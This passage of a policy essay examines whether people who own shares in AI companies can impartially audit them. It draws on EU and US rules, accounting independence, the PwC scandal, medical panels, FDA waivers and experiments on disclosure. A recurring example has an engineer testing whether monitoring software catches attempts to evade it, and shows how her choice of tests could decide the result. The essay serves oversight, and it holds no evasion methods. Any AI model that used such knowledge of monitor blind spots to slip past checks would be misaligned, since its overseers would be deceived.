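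This is a good answer to the shortage of auditors because it admits people with inside knowledge but requires them to give up their current interests. The engineer could start work for the Commission the week after she left Anthropic, but if shares count as a current tie, as they surely should, she would first have to sell all of hers, and the lock-up would prevent that. The security specialist would have to sell his Meta shares, and the analyst could not serve while her husband worked at Anthropic. This approach would be stricter on competitors than any of the evaluators' own policies.

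Uuk also wants public declarations covering the previous three years, a 12-month ban on joining an AI company after an evaluation, and a duty on the Commission to remove experts whose independence is compromised. None of these recommendations to the Commission has legal force.

Companies choose the remaining evaluators themselves, as Anthropic chose METR. The AI Office wants to score these evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, such evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts asked for clarification of the criteria for financial and management independence, among other things. The Commission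 says the report reflects the AI Office's current views, which may change.

A score could work better than a pass or fail. An evaluator with 50 staff, one of whom owned a few shares in the AI company, might lose one point, while an evaluator whose research director owned $3 million of the shares might lose every point. The AI Office would still have to ask about the people on the particular team, because an evaluator with an excellent score as an organisation could still send someone with a conflict of interest.

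### American law and bills

No general federal law in the United States requires frontier AI companies to hire outside auditors. The White House accord is voluntary, so an auditor who owned shares in a company would not break any law by agreeing to audit it. Ordinary laws against fraud and insider trading would still apply to the auditor.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The Act doesn't require them to use outside evaluators or limit what those evaluators may own. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Its amended form, due to take effect in January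 2027, follows a similar approach and also has no rule on evaluators' shares.

A company could therefore comply with either law while relying on an evaluator who owned millions of dollars of its stock. The public would learn that an outsider was involved and might reasonably assume they were impartial. Requiring the company to publish the evaluator's conflict-of-interest policy would be a small addition to the reports it already has to write.

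Lawmakers may soon go further. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, as News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October, although legislators are still learning what evaluators do. The leading American model is the licensed outside body for which Kalkar and colleagues wrote their recusal rule, known as an independent verification organisation. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how far four governments have got with it:

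- Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme lasting several years. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five of these organisations, and a company that obtains their certification would be in a better position if someone sued it.
- In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties support, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. The auditors would report to federal overseers. Its sponsors introduced it in the House in July 2026.
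- California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. The bill failed this session.
- Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

Only Connecticut's scheme is law. A rule on shares is also most urgent there, because the department will have to decide which organisations to approve. It could approve only those that adopt the recusal rule Kalkar and colleagues recommend. An evaluator with a policy like Transluce's would need to change very little to comply.

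The greater concern in an AI Frontiers article is the organisations' income. Under these schemes, the developer would typically choose and pay its certifier, so a strict certifier might lose customers to a lenient one. The article proposes that governments instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay for the resulting harm, so it would have a strong reason to look for problems.

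Insurance would deliberately give the examiner a financial stake that rewards caution. But the engineer best qualified to inspect the monitoring software for the insurer might own 10,000 shares in the AI company. She might hope for a favourable result even though her employer wants an accurate one, so insurers would also need a rule on share ownership.

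## How do other fields treat experts who own shares in what they judge?

Accountants, doctors and government officials have had rules about this for decades. An accountant who audits a listed company in the United States may not own any shares in it. Medical panels that write treatment guidelines are supposed to make their members sell shares in companies the guidelines affect, though a minority of members may keep other ties to industry. US law makes it a crime for federal officials to work on matters that affect their own investments, but it exempts small holdings and allows waivers. AI evaluators can adopt many of these rules, but they have far fewer experts to choose from, and no authority punishes them for breaking their own rules.

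### The accountants' rule

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must publish accounts that an independent accountant has audited. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, defines independence in Rule 2-01 of its *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*. An accountant is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that she could not judge the client impartially. The Supreme Court wrote in 1984, in a passage the SEC has quoted, that accurate financial statements are not enough because "the public must also perceive them as being accurate".

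The rule then names the people at the accounting firm whose investments matter:

- everyone on the audit team, including colleagues whom the team consults on technical questions
- everyone who supervises the audit, up to the firm's chief executive, and anyone who checks its quality or recommends the lead partner's pay
- partners and managers who provide ten or more hours of other services to the same client
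- all other partners in the office where the lead partner mainly works.

These people and their spouses, unmarried partners and dependants may not have any direct investment in the client, however small, including shares, options and bonds. They may not have a "material" indirect investment either, but an ordinary holding in a diversified fund is allowed. The ban can also cover investments in a company that has invested in the client. For example, an accountant auditing Anthropic could not own Amazon shares if Amazon's stake in Anthropic was material to Amazon and gave it significant influence.

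The code of the profession's global ethics board, IESBA (2025), has a ban very similar to the SEC's. The main difference is how they treat funds. Under the code, an investment through a fund is direct only if the investor can control the fund or influence its choices, whereas the SEC also looks at what the fund owns.

| Holding | SEC rule | International code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A team member owns one share in the client | Forbidden | Forbidden |
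| A team member has $1 million in a non-diversified fund that keeps 30% of its money in the client | Forbidden, because a share of 20% or more makes the investment direct | Forbidden only if it is material, which may depend on her family's wealth |
| A team member's husband earned shares by working for the client | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The same, but his wife is only a partner in the lead partner's office | Allowed until he can sell, and for up to 30 days after that | Allowed until he can sell, and then he must do so as soon as practicable |
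| A team member's sister owns shares in the client | Usually allowed up to 5% of the company | If the team member knows, the firm must consider whether the sister should sell or the team member should leave |

Either version would improve on the ban proposed for lead auditors of AI companies, which doesn't restrict indirect equity. The SEC's 20% test is easier to apply, because an evaluator can look up what a fund owns without asking how rich the auditor is. The list of people is also useful because it includes supervisors who never run a test, whom Transluce's automatic recusal rule seems to leave out.

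The rule applies equally to the lead partner and the newest member of the team, but it covers only the accounting firm's own people. If the firm hires an outside specialist, such as a geologist to estimate a mining company's reserves, US auditing standards require the firm to assess the specialist's objectivity but don't automatically exclude her for owning shares. Accounting therefore has a compromise for scarce expertise, similar to the one for supporting auditors. However, the geologist usually supplies one estimate that the accountants can compare with other evidence, while the engineer might be the only person who understands the monitoring software.

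Under the SEC's rule, the engineer could not join an audit of Anthropic as an employee of the audit firm. When a firm takes on a new client, the people covered must get rid of their holdings before the firm signs the engagement letter or starts planning, whichever comes first, even if a lock-up prevents them from selling. The rule also bars a client's former employees from auditing any period in which they worked there, so the engineer could not audit that period even if she sold her shares.

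That last restriction makes sense for financial accounts, which cover a particular year. But an AI audit in 2027 might examine software that the engineer wrote in 2023 and the company still uses. A better rule for AI would bar her from auditing any system she helped build, for as long as the company relies on it.

Accounting firms can follow such strict rules because they are so large. PricewaterhouseCoopers had about 39,000 professionals in the United States in 1999, so it could replace almost anyone on an audit. Specialist AI evaluators such as METR are far smaller. Audit clients also have a strong reason to care whether their auditor is independent, because the SEC can refuse accounts audited by someone who isn't. An AI company faces no comparable penalty if its evaluator breaks the evaluator's own policy.

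### The PricewaterhouseCoopers case

Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand merged in July 1998 to form PricewaterhouseCoopers. Six months later, the SEC (1999) censured the new firm because its pension fund and some of its partners and managers had bought shares in its clients more than 70 times. Much of this was discovered in its office in Tampa, Florida, and the firm told its partners that what had happened there was "aberrant". The SEC made the firm investigate itself under the supervision of an outside lawyer, Jess Fardella.

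In March 1999 PricewaterhouseCoopers asked all its professionals to report any independence violations since their last annual declaration. The form warned them that they might have to produce brokerage statements and that lying to the SEC could be a crime. They reported 8,064 violations, and 1,301 of the 2,698 partners (48%) reported at least one, according to *Report of the Internal Investigation of Independence Issues at PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (Fardella, Hollander-Blumoff and colleagues, 2000).

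The investigators then compared the forms of 200 randomly chosen partners with their tax returns and account statements. They found that 77.5% of these partners had left out at least one violation. Counting both reported and unreported violations, 86.5% had broken the rules.

All 12 regional partners who helped run the firm's independence programme also reported violations, including one who reported 38. So did 31 of the 43 partners on the firm's two most senior bodies.

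Deliberate evasion seems to have been rare. People most often explained violations by saying they had not checked the list of forbidden companies, which accounted for 3,545 cases. They attributed another 1,561 to misunderstanding the rules and 671 to not knowing what their spouses had bought. By the firm's count, the merger caused nearly half of the reported violations, because staff from each old firm could no longer invest in the other's clients.

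The totals make the problem look worse than it was. The investigators counted every fund and every family member separately, and did not record how much money was involved. One partner had 35 violations from a single stock because he was working on the audits of 35 related funds. Another led the audit of a company in which his wife had owned $250 of shares through a neighbourhood investment club without his knowledge. Only about 60 people reported an interest in a client or one of its affiliates while working on the audit. Still, most of the partners made errors in their own figures, even though they were experts in checking other people's.

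Nobody knows whether any of this affected an audit. CNN's *SEC hits Pricewaterhouse* (2000) reported that the firm's leaders insisted it had not. The investigators found no sign that it had, but they had not looked for one. The case is therefore evidence about whether people obey a rule on owning shares, but it is almost no evidence about whether owning shares biases them.

People who had violations involving clients they helped to audit had 184 violations, and about 33 of these came from investments they had acquired in earlier jobs. The investigators concluded that the firm had not screened recruits well enough when they joined, which is when an AI evaluator would need to ask the engineer about her options. A tax partner at the Tampa office owned shares in four clients. He told the firm that he had given them to his three adult children, and the firm accepted this, but the shares had gone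 to only one child. This happened decades before Bak-Coleman imagined the brother and sister with an AI company, and a gift to a close relative is still an easy way around a ban on shares.

### What changed afterwards

PricewaterhouseCoopers stopped relying on its staff to spot their own violations. It required partners and managers to enter all their investments into a database, including those they thought were allowed. A computer compared the entries with the list of clients and sent owners notices to sell any that matched. The firm also began auditing people's entries throughout the year, starting with senior management, and made everyone pass a test on the rules. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to dismissal. *Closed independence matters* reports that the accountants' professional body opened its own investigations of some of the people involved.

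In June 2000 the five largest accounting firms agreed to review their partners' and managers' investments under the supervision of outside lawyers, according to the SEC's *All Big 5 Accounting Firms Agree To Participate in Voluntary Program* (2000). In return, the SEC promised not to punish most of the violations they reported, except for the worst cases, such as a senior auditor who owned shares in a company she was auditing. A similar amnesty could suit AI evaluators, which have only just written their policies and may already have staff who break them without realising it.

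The SEC also narrowed its rule, which had barred partners from owning shares in any of their firm's audit clients, even one that a distant office audited. *Critical of Special Report* (2000), a letter in the Journal of Accountancy, argued that the vast majority of the violations were minor and would be legal under the rules the SEC was proposing. The current rule covers fewer people, but firms must enforce it more strictly. Those that audit more than 500 listed companies need annual inspections, a way of disciplining people and an automated system to track investments. A firm with good controls can still count as independent if someone breaks the rule unknowingly and promptly corrects the violation, which gives firms a reason to invest in controls.

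An evaluator with a few dozen staff doesn't need a computer system to check their shareholdings, because one trusted person could read everyone's account statements in a week. But OpenAI shares have no ticker and may not appear on any brokerage statement, so she would also have to ask for option agreements and records of past awards. She should do this before each audit and again during it, because the old annual forms at PricewaterhouseCoopers had led people to think that only the day of the declaration mattered.

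### Medical guideline panels

Doctors often choose treatments by following guidelines, which a panel of 10 to 20 experts typically writes. The experts who know most about a drug have often worked with its manufacturer. The Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the US government and the public on health, addressed this in the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011). Its standard has five main parts:

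- Candidates disclose their interests in writing before anyone appoints them, including interests they expect to acquire.
- The panel discusses these before starting work, and each member explains how hers might affect particular recommendations.
- Members sell any investments that they or their families have in companies the guideline could affect.
- Members have no conflicts of interest if possible, and those who do are never more than a minority.
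- Nobody who chairs the panel has a conflict, and whoever pays for the guideline has no part in writing it.

Under the third part of the standard, every member should sell their shares, which is closer to Apollo's rule than to the compromise that Brundage and colleagues proposed. People who want to let shareholders help with AI audits could easily cite the last two parts, because a chair without conflicts and a minority with them is much like a lead auditor without shares and supporting auditors who own some. But the conflicts that the institute tolerated were mostly of another kind, such as a surgeon's income from the operation under review, which she could give up only by changing her career.

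The institute also suggested that an indispensable expert with a conflict could advise the panel as a consultant or comment on its drafts, but generally should not be a member. The equivalent in an AI audit would be to interview the engineer without putting her on the team.

Discussing conflicts openly also helps because people judge their colleagues more sceptically than themselves. In a survey the institute cites, 7% of guideline authors thought their own ties to industry had affected their recommendations, while nearly 20% thought their co-authors' recommendations were open to such influence. Evaluators could adopt this part of the standard immediately at no cost.

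Other medical bodies are more permissive. In 2008 the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let up to half of a panel have ties to industry, as long as the chair had none. Members with ties could discuss recommendations related to those ties but not vote on them. AHA/ACC (2025) still defend including such experts, arguing that they can make guidelines more valuable if the panel discloses and manages their ties properly. The American College of Chest Physicians has tried putting specialists in research methods, who have no conflicts, in the lead. They rate the quality of the evidence and work with clinical experts who may have some conflicts.

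The chest physicians' approach would suit an AI audit better than the voting rule would. An audit team does not usually vote. Its conclusions come from hundreds of small decisions about which tests to run and how to read the results, and the engineer would still be involved in all of them if she were kept out of a final vote. But a statistician without shares could decide in advance what counts as a pass, and then grade the tests. The proportions don't transfer well either. If half of a six-person team owns shares and only two members may read the most sensitive files, both readers could be shareholders.

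The institute could not force anyone to adopt its standard, and few did at first. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2012), in *Conflict of Interest Policies for Organizations*, compared the policies of organisations that produce many guidelines with seven of the institute's recommendations on conflicts. No organisation met all seven, and nine met none. This was only a year after the standard appeared, so some may not have updated their policies yet. But disclosure was not a new idea, and American Medical News (2012) reported on a study in which fewer than half of the guidelines gave any information about panel members' financial conflicts. AEF-1 is also voluntary. Its early adopters helped to create it, so their compliance is little evidence of how a reluctant evaluator would behave.

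### US government officials

Federal officials face a harsher penalty than accountants or doctors. Under section 208 of the federal criminal code, an official may not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if she knows that it would directly and predictably affect her finances. Giving advice or investigating counts as taking part. Her spouse's and minor children's investments count as hers, and so do the interests of an organisation she is negotiating with for a job. An official who breaks this law can go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if she broke it wilfully.

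The law lets her own any investment, as long as she stays out of matters that would affect it. If the engineer joined a federal agency that tested AI models, for example, she could keep her 10,000 Anthropic shares and work on something else. She might also have to stay out of a decision about Meta if it was likely to send Meta's customers to Anthropic, because that would affect her shares. The criminal law is stricter in this respect than most evaluators' rules, which concern only shares in the company under evaluation.

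The rules for government officials are more lenient about small holdings. They have long let an official work on a matter if she and her immediate family own no more than $15,000 of shares in the companies directly involved. The limit is $25,000 for other affected companies, such as competitors. Diversified funds don't count, and officials may also hold up to $50,000 in funds that specialise in the relevant industry. At the offering price of $83, an official could own 180 Anthropic shares and still take part in a review of the company.

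These limits would help Transluce, which has to decide what makes a financial interest "significant". They would also keep an evaluator from losing a good auditor over $500 of shares. But the exemption for small shareholdings applies only to publicly traded shares. That is sensible, because anyone can look up the price of an Anthropic share, while an OpenAI share may be worth whatever the next approved buyer will pay. An evaluator that copied the limits should therefore also treat any holding in a private AI company as too large.

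An official with more than that can ask for a waiver or sell her shares. The person who appointed her may grant a waiver in writing if she has fully disclosed the interest and it is not substantial enough to be likely to affect her work. If the government requires her to sell, she can apply before the sale for a certificate of divestiture, which postpones the tax on her gain as long as she puts the money into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days.

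Suppose an official paid $100,000 for shares that are now worth $1.1 million. If she sold them, she would normally owe $200,000 in tax at a federal rate of 20%. With a certificate, she owes nothing until she sells the new investments, which removes one of the best excuses for keeping the shares. A certificate would help the engineer less, because it covers only gains on a sale and her largest tax bill comes from exercising her options.

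Congress would have to change the law to extend these certificates to a private evaluator's staff. Alternatively, government employees could do the most sensitive audits themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine areas, including aviation safety and nuclear cybersecurity, and found that governments tend to be more involved where the risks are severe and the information is sensitive. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical AI tests, particularly those that require access to a model's internal workings, and leave most governance and security reviews to private firms. Their study describes how these industries work and doesn't measure which arrangement works best. But in the United States, using government employees would put the auditors with the deepest access under a criminal conflict-of-interest law and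 entitle the permanent staff among them to tax relief.

It would not make experts less scarce. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this work, and a government salary is much less attractive than stock options in an AI company.

### Waivers for drug advisers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most experience deciding when an expert is too valuable to exclude. The outside scientists on its drug committees count as temporary government employees, so section 208 applies to them. But Congress created an extra waiver for advisory committees, which lets an adviser take part despite a substantial interest if the official responsible for her appointment certifies that the need for her services outweighs the potential conflict.

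For years the FDA granted waivers generously. According to the Institute of Medicine's report, advisers regularly disclosed large interests and rarely stepped aside. In 2007 Congress told the agency to cut its waiver rate by a quarter over five years. Waivers became rare after the FDA adopted its own stricter policy the next year, which generally barred advisers with more than $50,000 in conflicting interests from taking part, no matter how much the committee needed them.

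FDA officials soon complained that they had trouble finding qualified advisers, and in 2012 Congress abolished the cap. There were vacancies, but it is unclear whether the stricter rules caused them. The agency had been granting fewer waivers than the cap allowed, so the cap itself can't have kept many people out. The $50,000 limit may have done so, as may the long financial forms and slow appointments, which would also have discouraged people with no conflicts. The rules may have done more harm by changing who served than by leaving seats empty, since Cooper and Golec found that the committees' average expertise fell sharply.

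The FDA found it hard to replace its preferred advisers, even though tens of thousands of American doctors specialise in cancer or heart disease. Far fewer people could lead an audit of a frontier AI company, which is a reason to worry about banning all shareholders from AI audits. However, an auditor has to sell her shares only once, whereas much of what disqualified the FDA's advisers was research funding and consulting work, which they would have had to give up repeatedly.

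The FDA's $50,000 limit is the part most worth copying. The FDA decided that some conflicts were too large to allow even when experts are scarce, but the proposal from Brundage and colleagues has no such limit. The engineer with $830,000 of Anthropic shares would be far above the FDA's limit. A former employee who could not yet sell her last $20,000 of OpenAI shares would be below it, and an evaluator could explain in writing why nobody else could do her job.

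Someone other than the person who wants to hire her should approve that explanation. An FDA adviser got her waiver from an official who did not sit on the committee, and the agency could ignore the committee's vote. At a small evaluator, the director who needs the engineer by January might also decide whether she is indispensable. The AI Evaluator Forum could review such exceptions for its members, but they all recruit from the same small group of people and might be reluctant to refuse one another.

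## Do disclosure and limited roles work?

On the available evidence, disclosure and limited roles work only partly. Brundage and colleagues proposed a compromise in which a shareholder may support an audit if she discloses her shares and someone without shares leads it. In experiments, people often failed to adjust enough for a conflict of interest they knew about, and some advisers gave worse advice after disclosing one. Disclosure worked better when it led advisers to give up the conflicting interest. A narrow role limits how much of an audit a shareholder can affect, but she may still determine the most important finding if she chooses the tests or is the only person who can interpret them.

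### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore ran the best-known experiment on disclosure, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They paid 147 students to play a guessing game with six jars of coins. "Estimators" guessed how much money each jar held after seeing it for only about ten seconds from about three feet away. "Advisers" could examine the jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which an experimenter passed to a randomly chosen estimator.

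Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. The advisers' pay depended on which version of the game they were playing:

- In one version, advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and a note told the estimator so.
- In another, advisers earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50, and the estimator did not know this.
- In the last, advisers had the same reason to exaggerate, but a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator about it.

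The jars held $18.16 on average. The table gives the main results, from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

| Average | Paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, hidden | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
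| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when estimators knew about the advisers' incentive. The estimators seem to have discounted the advice a little more after reading the warning, but not nearly enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their errors grew by about 30% and their earnings fell, although the fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

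Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the estimator to discount his suggestion may raise it to compensate. He may also feel less guilty about exaggerating, because the estimator knows what the adviser stands to gain. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments and again concluded that disclosure can make advice more biased.

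Most people underestimated the value of the coin jars, so an inflated suggestion was often closer to the truth than an honest one, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. Cain and his colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 261 people and the sale prices of four local houses, about which the estimators had plenty of information. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to disclose it by hand $255,000. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, which usually brought them closer to the truth. Disclosure still affected the earnings of advisers and estimators in much the same way as in the first experiment.

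Auditors may not behave like these advisers, who were anonymous and knew they were exaggerating. An engineer who sincerely reads an unclear log as a harmless glitch isn't trying to mislead anyone. The estimators' difficulty is more likely to carry over to audits, because a reader who knows about her shares still has to work out how much they affected her judgment, and in which findings. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments in which disclosure worked best made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. They still consider disclosed conflicts dangerous in fields such as medicine.

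### When advisers can give up the conflict

In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) showed advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them how many were filled. The people they advised saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if they guessed the number of filled dots to within ten. Advisers earned $5 if the guess was too high, and $10 if it was too high by at least 100. When advisers could not avoid this conflict, disclosure made their advice more biased. Those who had to disclose their incentive overstated the number by 92 dots on average, compared with 29 for those who could keep it secret.

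In a second experiment, advisers could choose to earn $5 for an accurate guess instead. When their choice stayed secret, 63% took the scheme that rewarded exaggeration, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. The share of people who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who turned down that scheme gave ethical reasons, and they earned less on average than those who accepted it.

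A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a version in which advisers could choose whether to disclose. If they declined, the person they were advising was told so. In this version 23% accepted the conflict, compared with 16% under compulsory disclosure and 39% under secrecy. The public register that Brundage and colleagues suggest could apply the same pressure by showing who had refused to answer.

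By inference, disclosure should work best for someone like a former Meta employee, who can sell her shares and truthfully report that she has none. A former OpenAI employee who can't sell is more like the advisers who were stuck with their conflict. This is a problem for the compromise, because the best argument for letting shareholders support an audit is that some of them can't sell, and disclosure is least likely to improve those shareholders' behaviour.

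### Pressure on colleagues

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain describe an experiment with 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh. Half of them chose between two lotteries, one of which had clearly better prizes. The others advised them, and most of these advisers would win a prize only if the chooser took the worse lottery. When the advisers disclosed this, 76% of choosers took the worse lottery, compared with 42% when they did not.

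The choosers trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but they also felt more uncomfortable rejecting it, because they now knew the adviser would miss out on a prize if they did. They felt less pressure when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, and when they could decide in private or change their minds later.

The stakes in this experiment were chocolate bars and small gift cards. A lead auditor might know that calling a flaw serious could cost the engineer sitting beside him $30,000. We can only guess whether he would feel the same pressure, but an evaluator can easily guard against it. The engineer could give her form to a manager outside the team, and the lead could decide how to describe the flaw without her in the room.

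Disclosing a conflict may also harm honest people. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) ran six experiments with 1,766 people in which advisers gave good advice but still had to disclose a conflict. They describe a "disclosure penalty", in which disclosure damages the relationship even when the advice is good. A reader who discounts everything the engineer writes would also discount her harsh findings, which arguably deserve extra trust because they go against her own financial interest.

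In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study advisers who had reputations to protect. They suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This offers little reassurance about AI evaluators, because they would compete for the AI companies' business, while the people who need protection are those who read the evaluators' reports.

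### Would an expert reader do better?

The people in these experiments knew little about the subject and had nobody else to ask. By contrast, an audit's overseer, such as the evaluator's research director or an outside body that inspects audits, can read the evidence, order another test and take someone off the team. But expertise alone does not seem to make people use a disclosure.

John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, ran a trial at a medical journal with 838 expert reviewers and 1,480 research papers. They randomly showed some reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and withheld them from the others. Reviewers who saw the statements gave the papers an average score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from those who did not. Even when the authors had reported a conflict, the reviewers who knew about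 it scored the papers slightly higher, though the difference was small enough to be chance, so most of them could not have been marking such papers down by much.

The reviewers considered conflicts important and believed that they could correct for them. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019), from the university where one of the researchers works, suggests that the reviewers made no adjustment because they had no clear guidelines for doing so. A kinder explanation is that they could judge each paper's methods directly and found nothing to correct. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because it measured the scores but not their accuracy.

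An overseer of AI audits would probably face the same difficulty if she learned from the form only that the engineer owned 10,000 shares. She would need a rule for how to respond, such as a limit like the FDA's. Applying a limit is much easier than estimating how much the shares have shifted a colleague's judgement.

### Can a specialist decide the result?

Suppose the engineer's only job is to test whether her old employer's monitoring software catches attempts to evade it. Someone else has set the scope, and the team has agreed that the software passes if it catches 90 of 100 attempts. Say it catches 98% of familiar tricks and 60% of new ones. If she tries 90 familiar tricks and 10 new ones, it will catch about 94 and pass. If she tries 50 of each, it will catch about 79 and fail. She could count every result honestly and still decide the outcome through her choice of tricks.

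Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. In this example, the registered plan would also have to fix the mixture of tricks, and someone without shares would have to choose that mixture. But they also want auditors to be free to follow up surprises and try unstructured attacks. An evaluator can do both if it records each change to the plan, the reason for it and the name of the person who asked for it.

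A plan made in advance helps much less if only the engineer can read the logs. The lead will hear the engineer's interpretation first, and people find it hard to ignore the first answer they hear. In an unpublished experiment that Cain reports, 112 students answered questions such as what the population of the United States was. A suggested figure 50% too high or too low strongly affected their answers, and a warning that someone had chosen it to mislead them made no significant difference. By analogy, a lead who knows about the engineer's shares might still start from the engineer's view that a gap is minor.

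In the FDA study by Lurie and colleagues, leaving out members with financial ties changed no majority. That seems more reassuring, but the calculation assumes that everyone else would have voted the same way without them. Members with ties may have persuaded others during the discussion, and persuasion is the main way a specialist influences an audit team that never votes.

### Review by a colleague without shares

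A second opinion from an adviser without a conflict can make a conflicted adviser's advice better or worse, depending on how much the second adviser knows. *Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015) used the grid of dots again. The conflicted advisers knew the exact number of filled dots, while a second adviser, who had no conflict, could only study the grid. Conflicted advisers who knew about the second adviser overstated the number by 173 dots on average, compared with 105 for those who did not. Those who knew also admitted to acting more selfishly. The second opinion still helped overall, as 48% of the people with two advisers guessed correctly, compared with 29% of those with one.

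A later experiment varied what the second adviser knew and how much he charged. When he knew the exact number of dots and charged 50 cents, the conflicted advisers overstated it by 70, about half as much as in the other versions, and 80% of the people they advised guessed correctly. Only 9% guessed correctly when he had seen the grid for ten seconds and charged $3.

These advisers were lying deliberately for a few dollars, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about auditors. But the comparison suggests that a reviewer needs to know nearly as much as the person under review. A colleague who reads only the engineer's summary is in much the same position as the adviser who saw the grid for ten seconds. The engineer might even take less care because she assumes he will catch her mistakes. A colleague with the time and skill to interpret the full logs would be a much better safeguard, if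 the evaluator can find one and the company lets him see the logs.

### Signing and naming the lead auditor

The evidence for making lead auditors sign their findings is more mixed than Brundage and colleagues suggest.

The favourable evidence comes mainly from Britain, which made the partner in charge of an audit sign it personally. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the change, and also compared them with companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. Their results generally suggest that audits improved. Companies' accounts had fewer unexplained adjustments to profits, and fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target, according to the summary in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*. Audit fees also rose significantly. Liu (2017), in *Does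 the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, found that British analysts had better information after the change, partly because the audits were better.

The Netherlands introduced a similar rule, but Blay, Notbohm and colleagues found no substantial change in several measures of audit quality (*Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner*). Their tests suggest that they would have detected an effect large enough to matter.

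The United States chose a weaker rule. Since 2017, accounting firms have had to name the partner in charge, but on a separate form that they may file up to 35 days after the audit report becomes public. The partner still signs the report in the firm's name. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audit quality and fees both rose in the first year. But *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) also compared the affected companies with others that the rule had not newly affected. It found no significant difference attributable to the rule on eight of nine measures of quality. This second study is more convincing because it allows for changes that would have happened anyway, though it covers only the first few months.

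Naming audit partners may still be useful to investors. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that when a company has to correct its published accounts, the shares of other companies with the same audit partner do worse by 0.86 percentage points. Investors apparently treat one bad audit as a warning about the partner's other work, which they can do because corrections to accounts are public. AI companies have no equivalent duty to correct a safety claim that proves wrong, so a lead auditor's bad record might take years to emerge.

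Signatures also put the pressure on the lead, who owns no shares under the compromise. People below the partner do most of the work on a financial audit, and their counterparts in an AI audit could include shareholders. An evaluator could ask each specialist to sign her own part so that an overseer would at least know whose work to check first, though none of these studies tested that.

### Making the safeguards stronger

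The following recommendations are inferences from this evidence, since none of the experiments involved AI auditors.

Staff should disclose their shares before the evaluator assigns anyone to the audit, when it can still easily give the job to someone else. If the evaluator learns of an engineer's shares in the sixth week of an eight-week audit, she has already chosen tests and influenced her colleagues, and there may be no time to redo the work. The disclosure form should go to someone outside the team who follows written instructions about what to do at each level of holding.

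For a limited role to work, someone without shares should choose the tests and repeat part of the grading. Suppose the engineer grades 100 logs and wrongly clears ten. If a colleague without shares regrades 20 logs chosen at random, there is about a 90% chance that they include at least one of the ten. If she wrongly cleared only three, the chance falls to about half, so he should regrade every log when checking for rare but serious failures. He should also regrade before seeing her grades. This takes almost no extra effort, though, as with the accountants, it may not help much.

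The evaluator also needs the power to remove someone from the audit, which is hardest to arrange when experts are scarce. If the engineer is the only person who can read the logs, removing her leaves the audit with no conclusion about the monitoring software. A director with a deadline will be reluctant to do that, and the engineer will know it. The evaluator would have to be willing to state in its published report that it could not assess the software.

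## Which conflicts remain when no auditor owns shares?

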